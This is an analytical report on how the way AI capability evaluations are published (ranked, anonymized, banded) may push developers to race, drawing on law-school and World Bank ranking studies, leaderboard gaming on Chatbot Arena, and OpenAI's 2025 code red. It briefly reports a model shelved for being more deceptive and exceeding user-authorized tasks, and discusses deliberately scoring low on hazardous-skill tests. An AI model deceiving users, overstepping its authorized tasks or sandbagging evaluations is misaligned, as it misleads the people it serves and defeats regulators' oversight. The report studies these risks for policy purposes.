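# How the presentation of AI evaluation results affects racing between developers

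## What capability evaluations report and what racing means

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as write working software, answer graduate-level biology questions or break into a simulated computer network. It does not test how safely or honestly the system behaves. Developers, the companies that build AI systems, run capability evaluations on their own models. Government institutes, non-profit groups and commercial ranking sites also run them. Whoever publishes the results chooses whether to order systems by score or by name, whether to print the names, whether to give exact figures or broad grades, and whether to merge several tests into one number. These choices and the timing of publication make up the presentation format.

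The format of evaluation results matters partly because developers read them too. A leaderboard is a public list of named systems, ordered by score and updated as new systems appear. It ranks developers against their rivals, so a developer can drop in the ranking even if its own score hasn't changed. A developer that slips to second place may work faster, release earlier or cut precautions to get back in front. This is racing, and the concern is that a hurried developer may release a dangerous system before anyone understands it.

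### From test tasks to a score

An evaluator starts with a set of tasks and a way of grading them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023, lists several kinds of task that it uses: question sets that software grades automatically, long written tasks such as drafting a laboratory protocol, and agent tasks, in which the system works through many steps in a simulated environment. The evaluator runs the system on every task, often more than once (UK AISI's default in that report is ten times), marks each attempt, and averages the marks to get the score.

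An evaluation score is only an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar tasks. The score therefore depends on chance both in which tasks are chosen and in how the model answers, because a language model can answer the same question differently on a second try. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

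The standard error measures how much this luck typically shifts a score. If a system tries *n* pass/fail tasks once each and passes a share *p* of them, the standard error is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). A system that passes half of 100 tasks therefore has a standard error of √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. Repeating the tasks reduces the error. In an example from Miller, where task difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, *K* attempts at each task multiply the variance (the square of the standard error) by (1+2/*K*)/3. Ten attempts bring the error down from 5 points to about 3. Further attempts barely help, because most of the remaining error comes from which tasks happened to be in the test, and reducing that takes more tasks.

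Suppose a government institute tests the newest systems of three developers, A, B and C, on 100 tasks that require a hazardous skill, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack. A's system scores 62, B's scores 60 and C's scores 41, each with a standard error of 3 points. The government wants to act once any system scores above 50.

The test does not settle whether A ranks above B. The errors of two independent scores combine as √(3²+3²), or about 4.2 points, and the gap between A and B is only 2. If nothing favored either system beforehand, there is roughly a 68% chance that A is better. Two systems of exactly equal ability would score 3.4 points apart on average, so chance alone usually produces a gap larger than 2. A and B are clearly better than C, which trails them by 21 and 19 points, more than four times the combined error. The test also settles the government's question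 about the threshold of 50, since A and B score 12 and 10 points above it and C scores 9 below.

The evaluator can make the comparison slightly more precise by subtracting the scores task by task. A and B took the same tasks, and tasks that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other, so the subtraction cancels some of the noise the two scores share. If the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.5, the error of the gap under Miller's formula is 3 points instead of 4.2, and A's chance of being better rises to about 75%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the error of a gap depends on which two systems are compared, so publishing one error bar beside each name cannot in general support every comparison that readers will make.

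Published standard errors are also often too small. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one on DROP, a reading test in which many questions share one passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that held for the three developers, the true standard error would be between 5 and 7.5 points. The chance that A is better than B would drop to around 60%. More seriously for the government, the chance that C is already above 50 would rise from about 1 in 700 to as much as 1 in 9.

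The size of the error also depends on what the score is supposed to predict. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, reanalyzed the results of 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Counting every answer as a separate observation put the models in a clear order. But when they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all the subjects someone might care about, the ranks overlapped, and three models could plausibly hold fourth place.

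Ranking systems by score adds another bias, because the top score is probably due in part to luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks with 173 systems on its leaderboard. Two systems tied for first place at 79.2%, and the paper attributes about 0.9 points of that score to luck. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues also grouped systems whose order the data could not settle, and the leading group contained 13 systems.

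### Who publishes results

Developers publish scores for their own models, usually alongside a release. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) notes that companies report many of these scores without any standardized audit, so readers can hardly tell whether two models were tested under the same conditions. Developers have also reported error bars poorly. Miller singled out Meta's 2024 technical report on its Llama 3 models, which included confidence intervals, as an exception.

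Government institutes mostly test for dangers. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, gave results for three named OpenAI models on the institute's hardest simulated network. The two models in the title, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into the network in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute's trends report disclaims any comparison of developers and draws lines through the best score so far. UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. NIST charted the comparison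 with 95% confidence intervals.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, tests how well AI systems adapt to unfamiliar problems. Its *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task and leaves out any system that cost $10,000 or more to run. A system can therefore look good on the plot for either its low cost or its high score.

Commercial sites present results most like a sports league table. On October 6, 2026, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* showed the best model from each of 17 labs, led by Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 68.90%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.04% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 63.13%. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 66.97%, 0.07 points behind Sonnet 5.5. If these were simple pass rates on tasks tried once, showing that a 0.07-point gap was real would take about 3.5 million tasks, by Miller's formula for independent scores.

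Many commercial tables use a composite index, a single number combining several test results by fixed weights. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index built from nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The choice of weights is a judgment, and it can determine who leads when scores are close. Such indexes can also substitute for an official ranking where a government declines to publish one.

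### Racing and benchmark gaming

People and institutions often change their behavior because someone is measuring them, which social scientists call reactivity. A published ranking can cause two kinds of reactivity that are easy to confuse.

Racing concerns both how fast developers move and what precautions they take. According to *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), the usual formal models have each company trade the safety of its system against performance, and under a wide range of assumptions the companies compete by giving up safety. This result relies on the premise that reducing safety improves performance. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model competition for standing more directly. In their model, a developer's payoff is its expected win rate against rivals, weighted across skills such as mathematics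 and coding, minus the cost of its investment. If every developer improves by the same amount, win rates stay the same, but all of them have paid for the improvement.

Raman and colleagues found from public records of user votes and model usage that developers improve more in the categories where they lag. This is evidence about where developers direct their effort, but it does not show racing in the sense used here. A developer could shift its effort from mathematics to coding without hurrying a release or skipping a test. The study's model also has no term for safety.

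A developer games a benchmark when it raises its score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some developers tested many private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best result can inflate a score through luck alone. If 27 equally able variants each had an independent error of 3 points, the best of them would score about 6 points too high, three times A's lead over B.

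A developer can race while reporting honest scores, or game a test without rushing, so a change in how results are presented may affect one behavior and not the other. Secret test questions and a limit on private trials would make gaming harder, but developers would still have a ranking to compete over. Reporting broad bands instead of exact scores hides the gap between 62 and 60, which may give the developer at 60 less reason to hurry. But it would give a developer at 49 a strong reason to game the test if the next band started at 50.

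Developers could also game a test of hazardous skills by deliberately scoring low. If the government acts at a score of 50, a developer gains by scoring 49. But some customers will pay for the same skills. For example, people who defend software want the system that is best at finding its flaws. A developer may therefore want to look strong to buyers and weak to regulators on the same 100 tasks.

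### Five ways to publish the same results

The institute in the example could publish its results in at least five ways.

| Format | What the institute prints | Who is over 50? | Who leads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 1. A: 62; 2. B: 60; 3. C: 41 | A and B | A |
| Alphabetical | A: 62; B: 60; C: 41 | A and B | A, once a reader compares the scores |
| Anonymized | System 1: 60; System 2: 41; System 3: 62 | Two unnamed systems | An unnamed system |
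| Best result only | Highest score: 62 | At least one unnamed system | Not shown |
| Bands of 25 points | A: 50–74; B: 50–74; C: 25–49 | A and B | A and B level |

An anonymized report labels each system's results without identifying the system or its developer. Best-result reporting gives only the highest score that any tested system reached, without identifying whose it is. Bands, letter grades and pass marks are all kinds of coarse score.

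The ranked and alphabetical versions contain the same numbers and differ only in emphasis. With these names, even the order is the same. Labels only partly hide the developers' identities. A reader who knows from other tests that C's system is by far the weakest can guess that System 2 is C's. Using outside data to recover a ranking or an identity in this way is called reconstruction. The bands are useful to the government here only because one of their edges falls exactly at the threshold of 50. If the edges were at 40 and 65, all three developers would share a band, and readers couldn't tell from it which scores were above or below the threshold.

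The government needs to know that a system has passed 50 and, if it intends to act, which developer built it. It has little use for A's two-point lead over B, which is the least reliable part of the results and may also be the part most likely to make B hurry. A different presentation format might keep what governments and other users need while removing some of the pressure on developers. That depends on whether developers respond to published standings at all, and on how much they would learn about their rivals anyway.

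## How rankings change the institutions they rank

Most of what researchers know about how organizations respond to published rankings comes from outside AI. The most detailed evidence concerns American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked every year since 1990. Law school deans mostly dislike the ranking. *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006) reports that in 2003, 178 of the 186 deans of accredited schools signed a letter to applicants questioning its quality. Many of the schools whose deans signed were also working hard to rise in the ranking.

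In *Fear of Falling* (2007), the sociologists Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland tried to explain why. They conducted 140 in-depth interviews, averaging 45 minutes each, with law school administrators, faculty and staff. They also visited seven schools, questioned 93 prospective students and interviewed 30 business school administrators for comparison. Interviews can show what administrators did and what reasons they gave, but not what the schools would have done if nobody had ranked them. An administrator who resents the ranking may also blame it for changes that had other causes.

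### Two mechanisms

Espeland and Sauder trace reactivity to two mechanisms. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act on a ranking and so help make it true. Suppose a law school falls several places by bad luck. Some strong applicants see the lower rank and go elsewhere, so the next entering class has lower test scores. The magazine's formula counts test scores, so this pushes down the school's next rank. By then the school is worse by the magazine's measure, although nothing about it had changed before the first fall.

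A school's rank can also affect its later rank through donors and possibly through opinion surveys, though there is firmer evidence that applicants respond to rankings. One dean told the researchers that trustees ask why they should give more money to a school that is dropping, and that alumni donations start to decline. In 2003, 40% of a school's score came from surveys of academics and legal professionals, and respondents who know little about a school may rely on its last published rank. *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?* reports such an "echo effect" in the data that the magazine collects each year. But a 2001 study by Schmalbeck, which Sauder and Lancaster summarize, found that a fall in rank did not lower a school's reputation score in the next survey.

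A ranking can have these effects even if a dean doesn't believe in it, as long as the dean thinks applicants, employers and donors do. Sauder and Espeland consider this expectation a large part of why administrators who disdain the ranking still spend money on it.

Commensuration, the other mechanism, means turning different qualities into amounts on a single scale. *U.S. News* first chose what to count, which left out the quality of teaching, among other things. It then set weights, which in 2003 were 40% for the opinion surveys, 25% for selectivity in admissions, 20% for graduates' success in finding jobs and 15% for faculty resources. These weights determined how much of one quality could make up for a lack of another. Finally, the magazine added up each school's points, expressed the total as a percentage of the top school's, and sorted the schools by score.

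Those weights don't follow from anything about legal education. *U.S. News* has since changed its formula, and Tobin (2024), in *The Silly U.S. News Law School Rankings*, objected that measures the magazine treats as outcomes now make up over 60% of the score. Tobin published a rival ranking with different weights and called it just as valid as the original. The stated weights can also mislead readers about how much each factor affects rank. Sauder and Lancaster cite a 1998 study by Klein and Hamilton, which found that the typical entrance test score of a school's new students alone could explain 90% of the differences in rank.

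Sorting the schools by score then hides how far apart they are. Most law schools have similar total scores, with a few far above or below the rest, so a tiny change can move a school several places in the crowded part of the list. About 68% of the top 50 schools changed rank in a typical year. Sauder and Lancaster attribute most of this movement to differences too small to mean anything, but readers of the list still see one school overtaking another.

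### What schools did in response

Rankings changed how schools spent money. Administrators told Sauder and Espeland that they had increased spending on marketing, including glossy brochures for the people who fill out the magazine's opinion survey. They also shifted scholarships from students with financial need to students whose high test scores would raise the school's average.

The ranking also changed people's jobs. Career services staff had mainly counseled students, but their task became getting the employment figures as high as possible. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, which published the pair's later book *Engines of Anxiety*, admissions officers came under pressure to favor high test scores over other strengths. Deans spent time preparing explanations of their school's rank. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) describes reactions to a new ranking that ranged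 from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings and fear of layoffs.

Some law schools gamed the ranking formula. The acting president of the Association of American Law Schools listed several methods in 2002. A school could temporarily hire its own unemployed graduates and count them as employed. It could encourage unqualified people to apply, then reject them to look more selective. It could also admit a small first-year class with high scores and fill the empty seats later with transfer students from other schools.

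These responses differ in how much they change the school. A scholarship for a high-scoring student changes who attends, even if it doesn't improve teaching. A temporary job for an unemployed graduate changes little about the school except its reported employment rate. A minority of deans thought the ranking had done some good. One said that deans used to be able to talk up their programs freely, but that numbers made it "harder to pull the wool over people's eyes."

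### How much a change in rank costs

Sauder and Lancaster directly measured how applicants responded to rankings. They combined the *U.S. News* rankings from 1993 to 2003 with admissions data published between 1996 and 2003. In this period the magazine numbered only the top 50 schools and sorted the other 130 or so into three tiers, each listed alphabetically, so the effect of a single place can be estimated only for the top 50. Their model compared each school with itself in other years, so a school's location or long-standing reputation cannot explain the results. The model also controlled for school size and national changes in the number of applicants.

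| Outcome at a top-50 school | Estimated effect of rising one place |
|---|---|
| Applications received | about 19 more |
| Share of applicants scoring 160 or above on the entrance test (maximum 180) | 0.13 percentage points higher |
| Share of applicants whom the school admits | 0.2 points lower |
| Share of admitted students who enroll | 0.18 points higher |

A single place matters little, because the estimated 19 applications per place is about 1% of what the University of Wisconsin's law school was receiving in the mid-1990s. But schools sometimes move many places. Wisconsin fell from 23rd in the 1996 ranking to 43rd in 1997, and the following year its applications fell 20%, from 1,915 to 1,536, compared with an average fall of 9% across the top tier. If Wisconsin's applications had fallen only 9%, it would have received about 207 more. By this calculation, the drop in rank reduced applications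 by about 10 per place, roughly half the general estimate. The number of high-scoring applicants also fell, from 614 to 444.

The model can't rule out that some other change at a school, such as the departure of well-known professors, affected both its rank and its applications. But if most changes in rank come from tiny changes in score, applicants could hardly have noticed the underlying difference without the ranking, so the ranking itself is the more likely cause of the change in applications.

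Sauder and Lancaster also tested whether rankings are self-fulfilling. Each extra percentage point of high-scoring applicants raised a school's later rank by about half a place. Together, the two estimates imply that a fall of ten places would reduce the share of high-scoring applicants by 1.3 points, which would lower the school's rank by about another two-thirds of a place. The feedback loop through applicants therefore exists but fades quickly. Sauder and Lancaster describe a "spiraling" effect, which would require the feedback through other channels, such as donors and employers, to be much stronger.

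### A ranking designed to change governments

*U.S. News* sells rankings to readers, and its effects on law schools are mostly a by-product. The World Bank, by contrast, wanted its *Doing Business* report to make governments compete. The report scored countries on how quickly and cheaply a company could register, get a building permit or enforce a contract. By the end, it covered 190 countries, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. The Bank later replaced it with an unranked report.

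The Bank first published the data without ranks, then added lists of the best and worst performers in 2005, and ranked every country from 2006. A 2005 staff report gave the reason: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win." Because the data came out before the ranking, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, could test whether the ranking had an effect beyond that of the numbers alone. They tested whether four measures of how hard it is to start a business (the number of procedures, the days, the cost and the minimum capital) improved faster from 2006 across 134 countries.

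The results were modest. All four measures were better after 2006 than before, but they had already been improving. Once the model allowed for a steady yearly trend, only cost and procedures showed an extra drop, of about 5% and 2% respectively. Each was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. The model carries part of each year's level into the next, so permanent effects of that size would build up over several years to about 15% and 9%.

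Even those figures are weak evidence about the presentation format. The Bank ranked all the countries at the same time, leaving no unranked group for comparison, and other changes around 2006 could have contributed. But Doshi and colleagues point out that the Bank introduced the ranking so gradually that even a real effect would have been hard to detect.

Officials' actions are better evidence that governments cared about their rankings. By 2015 more than 50 countries had committees that used the *Doing Business* data to plan reforms. Indonesia's president announced a plan to climb from 109th to 40th, and Russia's president set a target of 20th by 2018. India's government cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one, drew up a 98-point plan for its states, ranked them against one another, and lobbied the World Bank for better scores.

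Countries with committees made an average of 2.7 reforms a year between 2007 and 2014, while countries without them averaged 1.2. They also rose about one place per reform, compared with about half a place for the others, which suggests they picked the reforms that would raise their rank most. The committees may not have caused the difference, since governments that already cared about the ranking were probably more likely to set up a committee.

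Businesses may have benefited less than the scores implied. Doshi and colleagues found no systematic evidence of gaming, but they describe a 2011 study by Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett that found the formal rules behind the ranking were largely unrelated to what firms reported in surveys. In some countries that ranked poorly for construction permits, companies got permits faster than in countries that ranked well. A government could therefore improve its rank by changing rules that had little to do with how officials treated businesses.

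Doshi and colleagues also tested whether investors respond to a rank. They described an unnamed emerging market, based on India, to 150 American investment professionals. All saw the same figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income. Some also learned that the country ranked 30th in *Doing Business*, some that it ranked 130th, and the rest saw no rank. The investors rated their willingness to recommend investing there on a seven-point scale. Ratings from those who saw the rank of 130 were 1.1 points lower than from those who saw the rank of 30, and about 1 point lower than from those who saw no rank. Ratings from those who saw the rank of 30 were only 0.15 points higher than from those who saw no rank, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

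A bad rank thus hurt more than a good rank helped. This asymmetry is uncertain, because the gap between a bad rank and no rank shrank to 0.6 points and became statistically doubtful when the researchers adjusted for the investors' backgrounds and their guesses about where the country was. The experiment also doesn't show whether investors would have reacted differently to a score shown without a rank, since none of them saw one.

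### Why position stays contested when everyone improves

The number of places in a ranking is fixed, so one institution can rise only if another falls. In *Doing Business*, the countries without reform committees made reforms every year between 2007 and 2014 but still fell by an average of 13 places. New countries joining the list probably explain part of this fall, since the fall in normalized ranks was 5.

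An institution's published score can depend on how other institutions perform. In one of Sauder and Lancaster's examples, Yale earns 22 points in the *U.S. News* formula and the University of Alabama earns 10.4. Alabama's published score is its total as a percentage of Yale's, or 47.3. If Yale's total rose to 24, Alabama's score would drop to 43.3 without any change at Alabama. Similarly, a model's score on an AI leaderboard based on win rates can fall when competing models improve, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

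A law school that offers larger scholarships to high-scoring students takes some of them from its rivals. If the rivals match the offers, the students end up distributed roughly as before, and every school has less money for everything else. *Law schools try to bend published rankings, study finds* (Spokane Journal of Business, 2009) reports that some administrators called this an arms race. A school that stopped on its own would lose high-scoring students and fall in the rankings, so even a dean who thinks the contest wasteful has good reason to stay in it.

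The identity of the rival can matter too. In another experiment, Doshi and colleagues always told Indian citizens that India ranked 130th, but varied the rank they gave for China. When China ranked high, Indians considered India's rank more important and wanted their government to give the business climate a higher priority.

Competition for rank can benefit the public. If every country makes it quicker to register a business, entrepreneurs gain even if the ranks don't change. The World Bank was counting on this. But an institute that tests for hazardous AI skills measures them to control a danger, so it doesn't want developers' scores to rise faster.

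### What should carry over to AI developers

Commensuration should work almost the same way for AI, because the publisher of a composite index of AI benchmarks goes through the same steps as *U.S. News*. Abilities outside the index will tend to get less attention, and small differences in score will become differences in rank. Developers will probably also shift resources and game the rankings. There are already signs of both, since developers put extra effort into the categories where they trail and Meta tested 27 private variants.

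The self-fulfilling prophecy applies less well to AI evaluations. A law school's rank affects who enrolls, and those students' test scores count directly toward its next rank. A developer's good reputation doesn't make its model answer more questions correctly. A good result would have to attract customers, investors and recruits, whose money and work might then improve a later model. That is plausible, but it takes longer, and many other things affect how good the later model is.

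Outsiders may also rely less on AI rankings than on law school rankings. Sauder and Lancaster argue that a ranking is most useful as a signal where people can't easily judge quality for themselves. A student can't try several law schools before choosing one, but a company can test two AI models on its own work in an afternoon. Investors and politicians are less likely to run such tests, so their reactions may depend more on published rankings.

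Law schools faced one dominant ranker, while AI developers face several. Business schools also face several, so they are the best guide to the effects of this difference. Their deans told Sauder and Espeland that disagreement among rankings made small changes in rank less important and gave schools more control over their reputations. The schools still moved resources and gamed the formulas. More recently, a researcher named Moos compared schools' results in 13 rankings and accreditations with where prospective students sent their admission test scores. Poets&Quants' *In the Rankings Game, B-Schools Can Lose by Gaining, Gain by Losing* (2026) reports that five combinations of results were associated with more interest from students and one with less. Moos argued in Poets&Quants' *Maximizing Ranking Performance May Be a Losing Strategy for Business Schools* (2026) that the stakes of any single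 evaluation may be lower than university leaders fear. By the same reasoning, a developer that loses first place on one AI leaderboard can advertise its lead on another. This would help less if one leaderboard came to dominate, or if all of them ranked developers in the same order.

The timing of updates may matter more for racing than the number of rankers. *U.S. News* publishes its ranking each spring, so a school gains nothing by finishing an improvement three weeks early. An AI leaderboard changes whenever a new system appears, and a developer can usually improve its position only by releasing something. This rewards speed in a way the law school ranking never did. But if first place changes hands every few weeks, customers and investors may learn to ignore each change, and developers would then gain less by hurrying. The evidence from schools doesn't show which effect is larger.

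AI also has far fewer leading competitors. There are about 180 law schools, so one school's decision has little effect on the others. When three or four AI developers are close to the top, one release can push a particular rival out of first place, and that rival knows whom it has to beat. The law school data can't be used to study a contest for first place, because Yale had the highest score in every year that Sauder and Lancaster studied. Their estimates are averages over the whole top 50. Losing first place could do much more harm than falling from 23rd to 24th, or it could do no more harm.

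None of these studies measured whether ranked institutions cut precautions. The nearest parallel is a criticism of *Doing Business* that Doshi and colleagues record. A country could improve its score by making permits faster and cheaper, and critics said the Bank played down environmental assessments, which could increase the risk of natural disasters. Safety testing that delays a release likewise does nothing to raise a developer's score on a capability leaderboard.

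## How leaderboards put pressure on AI developers

When a rival passes a developer on a leaderboard, any harm to the developer comes only through people who act on the new ranking. Customers may switch models, investors may put their money elsewhere, researchers may prefer to work for the new leader, and journalists may write about the change. The developer's own staff may also become discouraged. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes several of these links in a simulation of the AI market, in which high scores attract customers and capital, and the capital pays for further improvement. The links are assumptions made to explore what would follow from them, so the simulation can't show how strong they are in reality.

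### What a change in rank costs

The best data concern customers. OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers send requests to hundreds of competing models, publishes how many tokens (fragments of text) each model processes. Raman and colleagues matched these figures to ratings on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and found that models rated within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the tokens.

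A band of 150 points is wide, since on the usual rating scale a model 150 points behind the leader still wins about 30% of the votes between them. The reward for a high standing may therefore be smaller than it looks. Good models would also attract users even if nobody ranked them, and Raman and colleagues don't claim that evaluation caused the patterns they found.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied usage on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. During 2025, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter usage at some point, and the most used model typically kept its lead for only a few months. Usage therefore shifts fast enough to give developers reason to worry about losing it.

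But usage doesn't simply follow benchmark scores. Programmers mostly chose models with scores close to the top, while people who wanted translation or role-play mostly chose much weaker ones. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, it drew usage mainly from older Sonnet models and had little effect on rivals. Most companies that used several models sent more than 90% of their requests to one of them. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that many companies kept older OpenAI models because they "work well enough." A developer may therefore lose few existing customers in the short run when a rival leads a leaderboard, though the lead could matter more to companies choosing their first model.

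Some users hardly look at leaderboards. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers recruited through the University of Waterloo and personal contacts. Seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues and other people they trusted, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards. Eight people are too few to say much about customers in general, and a leaderboard could still affect them indirectly if their advisers read it. The researchers who study language models, however, felt pressure to compare their work with the top-ranked systems.

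The evidence on investors mostly concerns their reactions to new models, not to leaderboard ranks. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares shares that are highly exposed to AI with less exposed ones. Over the three trading days around a release, the highly exposed shares did better by about 1.1 percentage points for 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and by about 0.3 points for 36 releases by other developers. Investors apparently care about releases from leading developers. But the gains went to AI-related companies as a group, which suggests that investors were not mainly moving money from one developer to another.

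Shares in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI fell 35.1% around the release of its rival Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Other important news came out in the same period, so Kimi K3 may not have caused the whole fall. Investors took longer to react to DeepSeek's R1, which was released on January 20, 2025. Prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27, after adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. Market commentators attributed part of that reaction to DeepSeek's claims of unusually efficient training, which capability leaderboards don't measure.

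No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated the effect of a change in rank on a model's usage or a developer's funding. This is hard because a new release usually changes a developer's rank and the quality of its product at the same time. Close results might offer a way around this problem, because luck partly decides which model comes first. Xu and colleagues found that in 12 of the 14 benchmarks they audited, the data couldn't separate the top model from at least one other. Researchers could compare the later usage of narrow winners and narrow runners-up. A consistent gap would suggest that ranking first itself increases usage.

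There is even less evidence about recruits. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that dozens of top OpenAI researchers left for Meta's new AI laboratory or for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. It does not connect their departures to leaderboards, and Thinking Machines, as a start-up, had no established standing to attract them.

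Journalists use benchmark scores to judge who is ahead. Goldman wrote that Google's Gemini 3 gained "credibility and momentum" from its results. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues, without presenting data, that striking capability findings attract press attention and that developers promote them for their own benefit. If so, a good result gives a developer useful publicity even when few customers read the leaderboard.

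### OpenAI's code red

The clearest account of a developer reacting to a rival's results comes from OpenAI. In mid-November 2025, Google released Gemini 3, which led on many benchmarks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned staff in a memo that month about "temporary economic headwinds" and "rough vibes" as Google caught up. The memo is evidence that a rival's success can affect morale, or at least that Altman expected it to.

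In another memo on Monday, December 1, Altman declared a "code red." According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work. The Decoder's *Altman memo* lists advertising and AI agents for shopping and health among the delayed projects, and says Pulse, a service for personalized briefings, lost priority. Altman also promised OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and said it beat Gemini 3 in the company's internal evaluations.

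Altman also told teams to pause work on the Sora video app, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Keegan in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*. On December 9, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, described the code red as an ordinary way to make a company focus, but he also said that a big part of it was improving the models faster (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*).

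OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports two early comparisons, in which GPT-5.2 tied Gemini 3 Pro at 62 on Artificial Analysis' coding index and scored 99% on a mathematics competition where Gemini scored 96%.

This was racing, in the sense of speeding up work to keep ahead of a rival, but it is less clear that leaderboards were the reason. Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, before Gemini 3 came out, so the new model's scores can't explain that growth. Much of the code red also concerned qualities that capability leaderboards mostly don't measure. AP reported plans in the memo to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization. OpenAI was also counting on raising another $100 billion and had forecast nearly $10 billion in ChatGPT revenue for the year, so it had reason to fear losing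 users regardless of its leaderboard rank.

The timing points to Gemini 3 as the trigger, since Altman declared the code red about two weeks after its release. He also told staff that the next model would beat Gemini 3 on evaluations, which suggests that the comparison mattered inside the company. Most likely, Google's growing user base was the underlying worry and Gemini 3's strong results made it urgent. The reports don't show how OpenAI would have reacted to either one alone.

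Altman's promise also relied on internal evaluations. OpenAI could run Gemini 3 on its own tests, so it would have learned how good the model was even if nobody had published a ranking. Public results matter because customers, investors and journalists use them to see who is ahead.

None of these reports documents OpenAI cutting precautions during the code red, and the work they describe as delayed was mostly commercial. *When Speed Beats Perfection* (Garner, 2025), a secondhand account, comes closest to such evidence. It says that OpenAI reportedly overruled some employees who thought GPT-5.2 needed more time, but it doesn't say whether they wanted that time for safety testing or for ordinary improvements. Outsiders rarely learn how long a developer planned to test a model, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that OpenAI's precautions stayed the same.

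In September 2026, OpenAI dropped a planned release date for safety reasons. It had launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, claiming that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). On September 28, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

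This case shows that competition doesn't always override a developer's safety standards. But holding the model back may have done little harm to OpenAI's standing, because it had released what it called the strongest model less than four weeks earlier. A developer in second place might have decided differently. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a poor product. A harder test of a developer's standards would be a model that customers would like and that only the safety staff wanted to delay.

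### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Gaming of leaderboards is easier to document than racing between developers. In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one of them, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, took second place on Chatbot Arena. It was not the version people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this model to suit human preferences. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, added the downloadable version to the site, and said it was updating its leaderboard policies.

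*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published later that month, examined the site more broadly. The paper, which had several authors from the AI developer Cohere, used data on 2 million comparisons ("battles") involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It also used about 5,800 random battles, collected between January and March 2025, to look for unreleased models. This search found the 27 private variants that Meta tested before Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Counting Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks, Meta had 43.

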